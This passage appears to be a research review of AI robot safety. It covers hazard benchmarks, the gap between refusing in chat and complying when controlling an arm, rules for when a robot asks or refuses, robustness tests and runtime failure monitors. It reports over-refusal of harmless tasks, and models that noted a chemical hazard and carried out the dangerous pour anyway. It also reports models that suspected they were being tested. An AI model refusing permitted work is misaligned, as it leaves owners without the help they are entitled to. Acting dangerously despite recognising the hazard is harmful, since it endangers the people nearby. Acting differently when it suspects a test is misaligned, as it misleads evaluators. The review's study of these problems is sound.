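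The three largest models correctly identified the most likely injury in the written scenes 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%. All the model families did worse on video than on text, and GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40%. The smaller, faster models that could run on board a robot generally scored lower than the large ones.

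Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to identify the last moment in each video when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Its answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is a large error when a bag of rice takes a second or two to spill.

In the image test, a model receives the limits of a particular robot, for example that it can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and has to point to objects the robot can handle. Models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model's ability to state that heavy objects are dangerous is of limited use if it can't identify from a picture which ones are too heavy for the robot.

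Those models date from 2025. Google DeepMind has since added ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when uncertain. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model yet in following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. The July announcement contains no scores and refers readers to a technical report. In November the company released another model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that DeepMind also published a test of resistance to deliberate misuse that month.

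### When the model has to act

Answering a question about a hazard is easier than avoiding one during a task, so several tests make the model act. Alt explains that SafeAgentBench puts the danger in the instruction, while in IS-Bench it arises in the scene during interactive household tasks. His own benchmark, SayDo, combines harmless-sounding instructions with a hazard in the scene, and compares how a model behaves in chat with how it behaves when controlling a robot arm.

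SayDo has eleven tasks, six in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. In one, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a board when the only free space is a toy box. Six recent models each ran every task ten times in six settings, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. An episode counted as unsafe if the model took the dangerous action at any point, even if it first refused and then gave in when the operator insisted.

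The rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Models chose the toy box for the knife in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step. The whole increase came from three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rose from 2% to 80%. Two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

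The two OpenAI models were cautious, but they also left more harmless tasks undone than the other four models. Alt included a harmless version of each task, with a wooden spoon in place of the knife. In the two settings with step-by-step control, one described in text and one in the simulator, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of these undone and GPT-6 Astra left 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models. Not all of these were wrongful refusals, since 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks followed a failed movement.

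Wrongful refusals matter more in a home than in a test, because most of what a household robot does is harmless. Suppose that one action in a hundred is dangerous, and that a robot refuses 90% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 actions, it will refuse 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Eleven out of every twelve refusals will be wrongful, and the owner may well start to ignore them all.

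A robot can sometimes find a safe way to do a job instead of declining it. When Alt added a safe option, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, models took it in 55% of single-answer episodes but in only 29% of episodes where they controlled the robot. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) also treats the choice between accepting and refusing as too narrow, and scores whether a robot should recover by itself or hand over to a person.

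### From the simulator to a real arm

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on RoboHarm, a benchmark of five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. The models refused 72% of the requests in text, but when they controlled a physical two-armed robot, they refused 18% of 612 trials. The other 82% did not all end in the dangerous outcome, because a robot can fail at a task it attempts. RoboHarm has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it cannot measure how often models wrongly refuse safe requests.

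The simulator predicted this result well, with a refusal rate of 19%. It was less accurate when three of the models controlled the robot's joint angles. They refused 31% of simulated trials and 41% of real ones. Under joint control, GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real toaster trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model controlling the simulated arm had raised this objection.

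Text scores are even less informative about a physical robot, because the question usually names the object, which a robot must recognise for itself. On the real robot, GPT-6 Sol never recognised a baby doll as a doll and took it for a bag. Claude Fable 5.1 did read the labels on bottles of ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials, but in 18 of those it still tried to pour them into one cup. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came partway through a task, so a hazard that appears after the robot has started may go unnoticed.

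The two studies disagree about OpenAI's models. Alt found no loss of safety when the models controlled a robot, whereas Sun and colleagues found that every model they tested refused less often. SayDo's models call ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place", while most of RoboHarm's steer the arm directly, which may give them less opportunity to consider the whole action. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because RoboHarm's models refused only 25% of tasks when they wrote programs using similar skills. The studies also used different tasks, and five or eleven tasks are too few to settle the disagreement.

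Both studies may also overstate how safely the models act. Where Alt could read a model's reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of dangerous single-answer episodes and 6% of dangerous episodes with step-by-step control. DeepSeek's model acted dangerously in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of the rest. Neither study covers how well the robot moves. A robot may correctly decide to carry the rice to the cupboard and still spill it, and simulated liquids and fabrics are poor substitutes for real ones.

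### Whose judgement the labels record

All these scores depend on somebody's opinion of what is dangerous. ASIMOV uses the opinion that got the most votes. In SayDo, a language model judged the written answers, and Alt checked 50 of the 12,658 himself and agreed with the model on 48. For ASIMOV-2.0, five people rated each written scene and each video, and the team dropped items on which the raters disagreed too much. The team set the agreement threshold for videos at 60%, or three of the five raters.

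This makes the data cleaner, but the finished benchmark doesn't show how often people disagree. The scores apply only to cases in which most raters gave the same answer. People disagree on some household questions, such as whether a six-year-old should be allowed to use a sharp knife. Sermanet and colleagues point out that people differ even over whether it is wrong to crack an egg.

Choosing the sources is also a judgement. Reports from American emergency departments describe burns, falls and poisonings in great detail, but omit harm that doesn't send anyone to hospital, such as a lost document or a ruined carpet.

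### Revising rules and listing hazards

Since people disagree and places differ, somebody has to adapt the rules to each site. In the kitchen, only the family knows that the grandmother keeps her tablets next to the bread. Sermanet and colleagues contrast a factory that wants its robots to freeze when people are around with a hospital that needs them to keep working near patients. *ARC* (2026) similarly notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model but doesn't determine what a particular robot is allowed to do in a particular building.

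People can also look for hazards before the robot starts work. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, propose a procedure for this. Red teaming means searching a plan for weaknesses as an opponent would. The team describes the robot's world as a set of states and a set of actions, then questions the description at three levels:

1. The software lists what could happen, as combinations of a state, an action and the state that results. With tablets on the counter, wiping the counter could put the tablets in the bin.
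2. It lists what each action takes for granted. Wiping the counter assumes that everything left there is rubbish.
3. It asks people broader questions, for example whether independent sources list known failures for this kind of work. The people decide which answers should change the description.

The team repeats the cycle until the remaining risks seem negligible. Even a small description gives them a lot to examine, since 50 states and 20 actions make 1,000 pairs. Sheetz and colleagues worked through eight settings, including a lunar habitat and a house with curious children and pets. For a team of robots on Mars, they tested each version of the description on 200 planning tasks, and the benefit levelled off around the sixth of ten rounds.

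ChatGPT supplied all the new states and actions in these experiments, and one of the researchers narrowed its suggestions to between two and five at each level. Sheetz and colleagues keep people in the procedure because they believe software alone should not make moral judgements that affect human safety. But the researcher who narrowed the suggestions is a NASA roboticist, so the experiments don't show how well a typical family would choose among them.

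One entry on such a list can cover many situations. *LEASH* (2026), another set of robot tasks, turns "no metal in the microwave" into six situations, including a foil-wrapped sandwich and a ceramic bowl with a fork in it. A person who writes the rule with a metal bowl in mind may not think of a fork left in a ceramic one.

### Built in or separate?

Researchers disagree about whether to train safety into the model that controls the robot or enforce it with a separate check. The best argument for training is that spotting a hazard takes the same understanding as doing the job. A model with information about the owner's goal and the whole scene can search for a safe way to achieve that goal, whereas a separate check may only be able to block the action. Interpreting rules also takes common sense, as the banana example showed.

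Some evidence suggests that training works. Jindal and colleagues trained models to reason about a robot's physical limits before answering, and the trained models outperformed all the general-purpose models the team had tested. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports a similar result for pointing at objects under safety constraints. Alt suggests that the OpenAI and Anthropic models did well in his simulator because their safety training covers more than conversation, though he could not test this.

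Kim and colleagues argue for checks that are separate from the robot's model. They point out that however well trained a model is, its mistakes will reach the motors unless engineers add something to block them, and that engineers can test and update a separate check without retraining the robot. They accept that any single check is limited. Filters on movements can't recognise a hazard that depends on meaning, and a language model used as a judge can itself hallucinate or fail in unfamiliar situations.

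SayDo strongly supports a separate check, because in 73% of unsafe episodes the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. In one episode, DeepSeek's model noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and then wrote, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out." More knowledge of chemistry would not have prevented this, but software that compared each pour with the laboratory's records could have.

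Developers can use both approaches. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together hard to get through. How much a second slice helps depends on where its holes are:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(check misses, given that the model missed)

Suppose the model misses 20% of hazards. If the check misses 20% of those, 4% of all hazards go undetected. If the check tends to miss the same hazards as the model, and so misses half of those the model missed, 10% go undetected.

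The burner task suggests that using the same model for both jobs could still help, because a model checking a plan in words might stop an action that it would carry out as the controller. When Sun and colleagues gave models a list of the objects and asked for a plan in words, the models refused to put the can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples. They never refused when they had the same list but controlled the simulated arm. The checker would need to know what is in the can, though, and on the real robot Claude Opus 5.5 usually noted only a "spray can".

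## What should a robot do with an ambiguous, impossible or dangerous instruction?

An owner leaves a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter and tells her robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". If the robot obeys without asking, it may pick the metal bowl and start a fire, and if it refuses, her food doesn't get heated. It should probably ask which bowl she means. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask a person for help.

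### Four kinds of instruction

Asking doesn't suit every instruction. Derner (2026) distinguishes four kinds of instruction in *CATWAY*. The kitchen examples here assume that metal bowls are not allowed in the microwave.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The robot can do it, the rules allow it, and it has one acceptable reading | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | Execute |
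| Ambiguous | It has several acceptable readings that lead to different actions | "Put the bowl in the microwave", when one plastic bowl holds soup and another holds rice | Ask |
| Infeasible | It needs an object, a place or an ability that the robot lacks | "Put the glass bowl in the microwave", when there is no glass bowl | Refuse |
| Unsafe | Taken literally, it breaks a safety rule, or the speaker has no authority to give it | "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" | Refuse |

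An instruction with two possible readings isn't always ambiguous. Derner left out cases where the choice was between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one.

The plastic and metal bowls are a borderline case because the right response depends on what the robot has recognised as well as on what the owner said. If the robot recognises that one bowl is metal and applies the rule, the instruction has only one acceptable reading. If it fails at either step, it has two readings to choose from.

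Impossible instructions can be dangerous because the robot may attempt something else instead. Derner cites research showing that vision-language-action models tend to act on impossible requests. Similarly, π0.5 often completed a familiar task when it was instructed to do a different one. If an owner asks a robot to microwave food in a glass bowl that isn't there, the robot could use a metal bowl instead.

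### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo corrects for a language model's unreliable confidence with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. The language model receives the instruction, a written list of the objects in view and a few examples from other scenes. It proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
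2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it assigns to each letter is that option's confidence score. (The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor score, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.)
3. Before the robot starts work, people collect 400 cases and label the right option in each. Software records the model's confidence in that option.
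4. The software uses these 400 scores to set a threshold that the right option would have reached in the desired share of cases.
5. At work, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one survives, the robot carries it out. If more than one survives, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the owner will accept failure in 15% of tasks. With *N* calibration cases and an accepted failure rate *ε*, the number of cases in which the right option must reach the threshold is

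(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*) = 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

The software sorts the 400 scores from highest to lowest and takes the 341st, say 0.18, as the threshold. The table shows what the robot then does in three situations.

| Situation | Confidence in plastic bowl | Confidence in metal bowl | Options that survive | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | 0.56 | 0.31 | Both bowls | Asks |
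| "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.91 | 0.04 | Plastic bowl | Acts correctly |
| The model misjudges the scene | 0.10 | 0.85 | Metal bowl | Acts wrongly, without asking |

The last row doesn't break the guarantee, because KnowNo only limits how often the right option drops out, and this case is among the 15% that the owner accepted. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower than in this example, so that options are kept more easily, in case the 400 cases happen to be unrepresentative.

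Long tasks need an extra precaution because errors accumulate. If a robot had an independent 85% chance of getting each of five steps right, it would complete the task only 44% of the time (0.85<sup>5</sup>). KnowNo therefore scores each multi-step calibration case by its weakest step, so that the chosen success rate applies to the whole task.

### Help in 92% of trials

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real arm that sorted three toy food items on a table. They simulated a person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but gave the planner only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the arm succeeded 74% of the time when it could ask for help, compared with 38% when it always carried out its top option without asking.

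However, it needed help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. With a simpler rule, which added options until their raw confidence scores reached a set total, the robot asked questions in every trial and succeeded in 72% of them. Some of the questions were unavoidable, because the planner couldn't have known the preferences that the team withheld. A robot that already knows most of a family's habits should need to ask fewer.

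KnowNo also achieved the required success rate with GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, but the robot had to ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E over A and B, whatever they contained.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- New tasks must come from the same mix of situations as the calibration cases.
- The written list of objects must be correct.
- The robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.
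- The person who helps must answer truthfully.

Any of these could easily fail to hold in the kitchen. A vision system might list a painted metal bowl as plastic, or the family might start cooking with utensils that appear in none of the 400 cases. New calibration cases take time to label. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step cases and four hours for 400 multi-step ones. They suggest that a household robot could collect such cases from its user.

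Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee weights every failure equally. Under a 15% failure allowance, putting a bowl in the wrong cupboard counts the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, which could start a fire.

### Putting a price on each mistake

CATWAY, which dates from November 2026, takes these differences into account. Derner assigns a loss to each combination of action and instruction, with higher numbers for worse outcomes:

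| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Carrying out an unsafe instruction is the worst mistake. Asking about one is also a small mistake, because the person might insist and get the robot to do it.

The software estimates the probability of each kind of instruction, then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by those probabilities. Suppose an instruction has a probability of 0.70 of being clear, 0.20 of being ambiguous, 0.05 of being infeasible and 0.05 of being unsafe:

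Execute: 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.15

Ask: 0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.85

Refuse: 0.70 × 4 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 3.40

The robot asks, even though the instruction is probably clear. With these losses, it executes an instruction only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot must be more than 18/19, or about 95%, sure that it is clear before executing it. Raising the loss for a dangerous execution from 20 to 100 would increase this threshold to about 99%. The robot would then ask more often, but it would not refuse more often, because that loss doesn't affect the choice between asking and refusing.

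The decision depends on how accurate the probabilities are. To estimate them, Derner has a language model classify each instruction ten times and score its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions converts the results into probabilities.

The ten classifications are not enough by themselves, because they often all agree. A version that relies on them alone adds a small number, *ν*, to the count for each kind, so that no kind has a probability of zero. After ten votes for "clear", the condition for executing becomes

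10 + *ν* > (5 + 2 + 18) × *ν*, so *ν* must be below 10/24, or about 0.42

Derner tested three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. In two of the six set-ups, the value of *ν* that best fitted the household data was above the limit, so the robot would have asked about every clear instruction, even when all ten votes were right. Adding the scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this.

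The full version of CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions in any set-up. In the 852 decisions this involved, it refused immediately 849 times and asked a question the other three times. A scripted reply that insisted on the instruction didn't change the result.

Several simpler methods did equally well on this measure, including one modelled on KnowNo. When Derner just stated the losses in the model's prompt, the model executed unsafe instructions five times in 852, a difference from CATWAY that could be due to chance. A record of zero in 142 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

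This caution made the robot less useful. CATWAY executed 72% of clear household instructions without a question, compared with 92% when the model simply chose between executing, asking and refusing. Its average loss was still much lower, at 0.28 per instruction against 0.83. CATWAY had not been fitted to the factory cell or the delivery robot, and its average loss there was almost the same as that of the method modelled on KnowNo. Its clearest advantage is that an operator can change the losses without refitting the probabilities.

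The models in these tests read descriptions of scenes and chose an action in text, without moving a robot, so they may look safer than they would be in a kitchen. For example, the models that Sun and colleagues tested refused far less often when they controlled a real robot. The losses also reflect Derner's own preferences, and operators or families might choose others.

### When a question won't help

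A robot may understand what its owner wants and still be unable to do it. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption and distinguishes uncertainty about what a person wants from the robot's inability to do it.

Their system first draws ten possible movements from the robot's learned policy. A world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next if it takes a given action, generates the likely outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". Conformal prediction then determines which options survive:

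- If one movement survives, the robot carries it out.
- If several options survive, it asks what the person wants.
- If only "none of the above" survives, it asks a person to steer the arm, and uses the corrections for further training.

In one experiment, an arm had to insert a table leg into a hole on the left or right. Suppose the instruction is to use the hole on "my dominant-hand side", but all ten predicted movements end at the right-hand hole. A model that only compares the available movements is likely to choose the right, since it has no other movement to pick. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is:

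P(option) = sum over possible meanings of P(option given the meaning) × P(meaning given the instruction)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the person being left-handed. None of the ten movements would then be right, so "none of the above" also gets a probability of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.08, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the person answers "left", only "none of the above" remains. More questions about the hole would then be useless, because the arm has no movement that reaches it.

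On a real robot arm, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15% compared with letting an uncalibrated model choose the movement. Having the model reason step by step before scoring the options worked less well. It classified almost every instruction as ambiguous, and with some methods the robot asked a question nearly every time.

The system also reduced how much people had to steer the robot. In the table-leg task, people intervened for 5% of the robot's steps on average, compared with 6% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 26% when the robot requested help whenever several trained versions of its policy disagreed. Disagreement is a poor reason to interrupt someone, since there may be several good ways to grasp the same cup. But these figures count each question as one step of steering, however long it takes to answer, so they understate the effort for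 an owner who has to come in from the garden.

### Pointing, and moving too soon

People also give instructions with their hands, and a robot may start before they have finished. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person shared the workspace with a two-armed robot. Most large robot datasets show the robot working alone, so a robot trained on them has no examples of waiting for someone to point or move a hand out of the way.

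In one HABIT task, a person points to one of four containers and the robot puts a bread roll in it. In early recordings, the person pointed right after the spoken instruction. A policy trained on these recordings began moving before the person pointed, apparently because it had learned to treat the instruction as its signal to start. Here too, the robot copied a coincidence in its demonstrations.

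Song and colleagues then varied the delay before pointing, up to 30 seconds. The new policy waited for the gesture for up to four minutes. They also told the people steering the robot during recording to act only on what they could see, because an operator who knows the script may reach for the right container before anyone has pointed, and a policy can't learn to respond to a signal that comes after the action.

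Timing also matters in shared work. In one task, the robot lifts the dishes off a tray so that a person can lay a napkin underneath. It can fail by lifting dishes from the wrong tray or by acting before the person is ready. In another, the person lifts objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it. When Song and colleagues first trained π0.5 on other HABIT tasks, it succeeded in 60% of dusting trials after 100 demonstrations. Without that earlier training, it never exceeded 45%, even after 200 demonstrations. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five percentage points.

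The evidence on pointing is weaker. The instructions in those tests also gave the target's position, such as the third container from the left, so the gesture added no information. The tests therefore don't show how well the robot would cope if the owner just pointed and said "that one". Training with a person present improved results with the containers, but π0.5 did about as well without it at picking up a doughnut.

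It can also be hard to tell from the robot's viewpoint what a person is pointing at. Song and colleagues recorded the person's own view with a head-mounted camera, but left it out of training to save computing power. A robot that has chosen the wrong container may not detect any ambiguity, in which case it won't ask which one the person meant.

### What questions demand of people

A robot's question only helps if the person can answer it. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, studied how a question's wording affects the result. Their method chooses to ask about the feature that best separates the possible objects. For example, if there are four cups, each a different colour, two large and two small, asking about colour identifies the cup at once, while asking about size leaves two possibilities.

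If several features work equally well, the method picks the one people remember most easily. In a survey of 1,200 people, colour ranked highest for cups and printed text for books and drinks, while size and material generally ranked low. For the two bowls, "the blue one or the grey one?" might therefore be easier to answer than "the plastic one or the metal one?". But the robot must still work out that the grey bowl is metal, because the instruction becomes unsafe if the owner chooses that bowl.

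Terashima and colleagues tested the questions with crowdsourced participants on scenes of everyday objects. With their method, software identified the right object from the person's answer 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when a vision-language model worded the question freely and 73.7% when the model's question was limited to a single feature of its choice. Participants also found the questions from the new method easiest to answer. The study tested only the first question, used pictures instead of a real robot, and assumed the software had detected the objects correctly.

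Wrong answers from the human helper weaken KnowNo's guarantee. Suppose that, in 100 tasks, the right option stays among those the robot is considering 85 times, and the robot asks for help 60 times. If one answer in ten is wrong, up to six more tasks fail, and the success rate could drop from 85% to 79%. Asking more often doesn't fix this, because each extra question can also get a wrong answer.

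A robot can make its questions easier to answer by suggesting likely options. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that observes which tasks a person does alone and which they give to the robot. If a receptionist says "assist the student", the robot might offer to escort the student to the washroom, because the receptionist usually gives it tasks that involve walking. The person still chooses, so a wrong guess does little harm. However, the robot has to keep a record of what people do and say around it, which some families may not want at home.

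Even easy questions interrupt people. If a robot asked for help as often as the one in KnowNo's sorting test, an owner who gave it 20 jobs a day would have to help with about 18 of them. A supervisor answering questions from several robots would be interrupted even more often. People may also dislike refusals, since Derner cites a user study in which they preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

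CATWAY can reflect these preferences through its losses, but this can make the robot less safe. In the worked example, the expected loss was 0.85 for asking and 2.15 for executing. If the owner finds questions so annoying that she triples all the losses for asking, the expected loss of asking rises to 2.55. The robot then executes the instruction, even though the chance that it is unsafe is still one in twenty.

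A separate limit on risk can prevent this. Derner tested a version of CATWAY that forbids execution whenever the estimated probability of danger exceeds a fixed level. With the original losses, adding the limit changed the average loss by no more than 0.004 per instruction.

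## Can a robot tell that it is in a situation it was not trained for?

A limit on risk protects people only if the robot's estimate of the risk is sound, and such estimates get worse when the robot meets something new. If a robot could recognise unfamiliar situations, it could slow down or ask for help. Whether it can do so depends partly on what has changed:

- Familiar things may look different, because the owner has replaced a light bulb or knocked the robot's camera.
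- They may behave differently. A full mug is heavier than an empty one, and a ripe peach is softer than an unripe one.
- They may appear in a misleading combination. Suppose a self-driving car follows a truck that is carrying traffic lights to a building site. The car's software may recognise both the truck and the lights, and still brake for a signal that controls nothing.

### A knocked camera

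Researchers mostly measure the effect of such changes in simulation, often with LIBERO, a widely used set of household tasks for a simulated arm. Ordinary LIBERO scores are a poor measure of how a robot handles unfamiliar situations because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved too little for the eye to notice, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. Recent models succeed at 97% to 99% of these tasks, according to a survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) reached 91.7% without training a policy, using software that looked up similar demonstrations and reused the movements.

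*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows some of the results for two of the models.

| What changed | Size of the change | OpenVLA-OFT's success | π0's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Main camera | Up to twice as far away, swung round the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turned by 2° to 10° | 59.7% | 15.8% |
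| Arm's starting pose | Joint angles shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 (probably radians, so about 6° to 29°) | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Objects | Extra objects added, or the target moved or turned | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | Different colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | Different textures on the walls, floor or table | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but some move the camera much further than an accidental knock would. An average over such a wide range doesn't show how large a change has to be before success drops. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) is more informative because it tests each change at three levels of severity. GR00T-N1.7, a model from Nvidia, succeeded 63% of the time with the smallest camera shift, 46% with the middle one and 29% with the largest. Errors in the robot's reading of its gripper position reduced success from 59.5% at the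 lowest level to 16.5% at the highest. Changes in brightness made little difference.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because it moves with the arm and sees the object from close up. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 16.8% of trials under camera changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera but left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. Two changes at once lowered success more than their separate effects would predict, which is a problem in a home where someone has moved both the lamp and the camera.

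More varied training also helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that included these kinds of changes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Because the model had trained on these kinds of changes, the higher scores don't show how it would handle a kind that was missing from its training.

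Models have improved since 2025. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. Its success rate was 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% with new starting poses. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, so it still failed about one task in five under the changed conditions. Yet among the policies Grachev and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus, their own lookup method lost the least performance.

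Tests on real robots give similar results, though with less control over what changes. Xing and colleagues misled a real arm by swapping the cameras it associated with two tasks. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures, gives success rates for the vision-language-action models of its time of up to 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones.

### A full mug

A robot can't see a change in an object's weight the way it can see a change in a camera image. LIBERO gives every object a tenth of the density of water, so a carton of milk weighs 31.7 grams, about as much as an empty one. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) filled the containers, which made them 8 to 25 times heavier and brought the milk carton to 308.9 grams. Six models then attempted 23 tasks with both the original and the heavier objects.

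For sealed containers, the only clue to the weight was a word in the instruction, such as "full". When the instruction included such a word and the carton was heavier, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12%, and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Most of the drop came from the change in wording. When Xu reworded the instruction but left the carton light, success fell nearly as far, and the added weight reduced it by at most 8 more percentage points.

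For open containers, Xu kept the instruction the same and made the coffee or soup visible. Success fell from 93% to 74% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0, and from 90% to 77% for π0.5. Weight may not explain all of this drop either, because Xu ran no trials with visible coffee at the original weight.

The movements are better evidence that the models don't take weight into account. People lift heavy objects more slowly than light ones. Xu compared the first ten movement commands after the gripper closed, and for most models the commands differed no more between full and original containers than between repeated attempts at the same task. Two models, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, lifted the visibly full containers faster. Xu suggests that because demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeded, a policy only needs to learn one lifting motion that works for many objects.

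Xu found that softness and fragility were harder to read from the models' internal signals than material or category. An arm that grips a ripe peach as firmly as an unripe one would fit this pattern, though Xu didn't make any object softer to test this.

### Soup in place of salad dressing

Zhou and colleagues told a model to put the salad dressing in a basket, but replaced the bottle with alphabet soup. The arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. Each part of these scenes was familiar, but the scene didn't match the instruction.

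Small displacements caused similar failures. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 reached that point at about 0.4 units. New combinations of steps also caused failures. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

A person would notice the missing bottle and stop. The policy continued because nothing in its training connected a missing object with stopping. The same would apply to the traffic lights on the truck if the car's software had learned only that a red light means brake. So engineers usually use separate software to detect situations the robot was not trained for.

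### What a monitor measures

A runtime monitor is software that monitors a robot as it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can measure how unusual the camera image is, how much the robot's possible actions differ from one another, or the internal activity of the model controlling the robot. It can also use a second model to analyze the video.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs and measures how unusual new input is. In its main version, a network learns to convert the images and robot positions from those runs into random noise clustered around zero. Unfamiliar input tends to land farther out, so the score is the squared distance from zero.

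What counts as unusual depends on the stage of the task, so the limit changes over time:

limit at time *t* = average score of successful runs at time *t* + width of the band at time *t*

Suppose the scores of successful towel-folding runs average 2 while the arm approaches and 6 during the folding, as the cloth crumples, and the band extends 3 above the average throughout. A score of 7 would trigger an alarm during the approach, when the limit is 5, but not during the folding, when it is 9. Conformal prediction sets the band's width so that at most a chosen share of successful runs raise an alarm. As with KnowNo, the guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and it doesn't cover the share of failures the monitor catches.

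Sentinel, an earlier monitor by Agia and colleagues, instead checks whether a policy's consecutive plans agree. Many policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many possible plans and compares the overlapping parts. If they differ greatly, the policy is probably failing. But a policy can also be consistently wrong, like the arm that reached for the missing bottle, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to look for failures during the run.

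SAFE reads signals from inside the vision-language-action model. In its experiments, when a model was failing, these signals moved into the same region whatever the task was. In one run, the signals entered this region only when the robot dropped a pot. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns the signals into a failure score. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond, whereas sampling ten actions instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower.

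### How well monitors tell good runs from bad

The SAFE team compared these approaches in simulation. Each figure below is the chance that a failed run gets a higher peak score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

| What the monitor measures | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its least likely action token | 55.8% | 61.6% |
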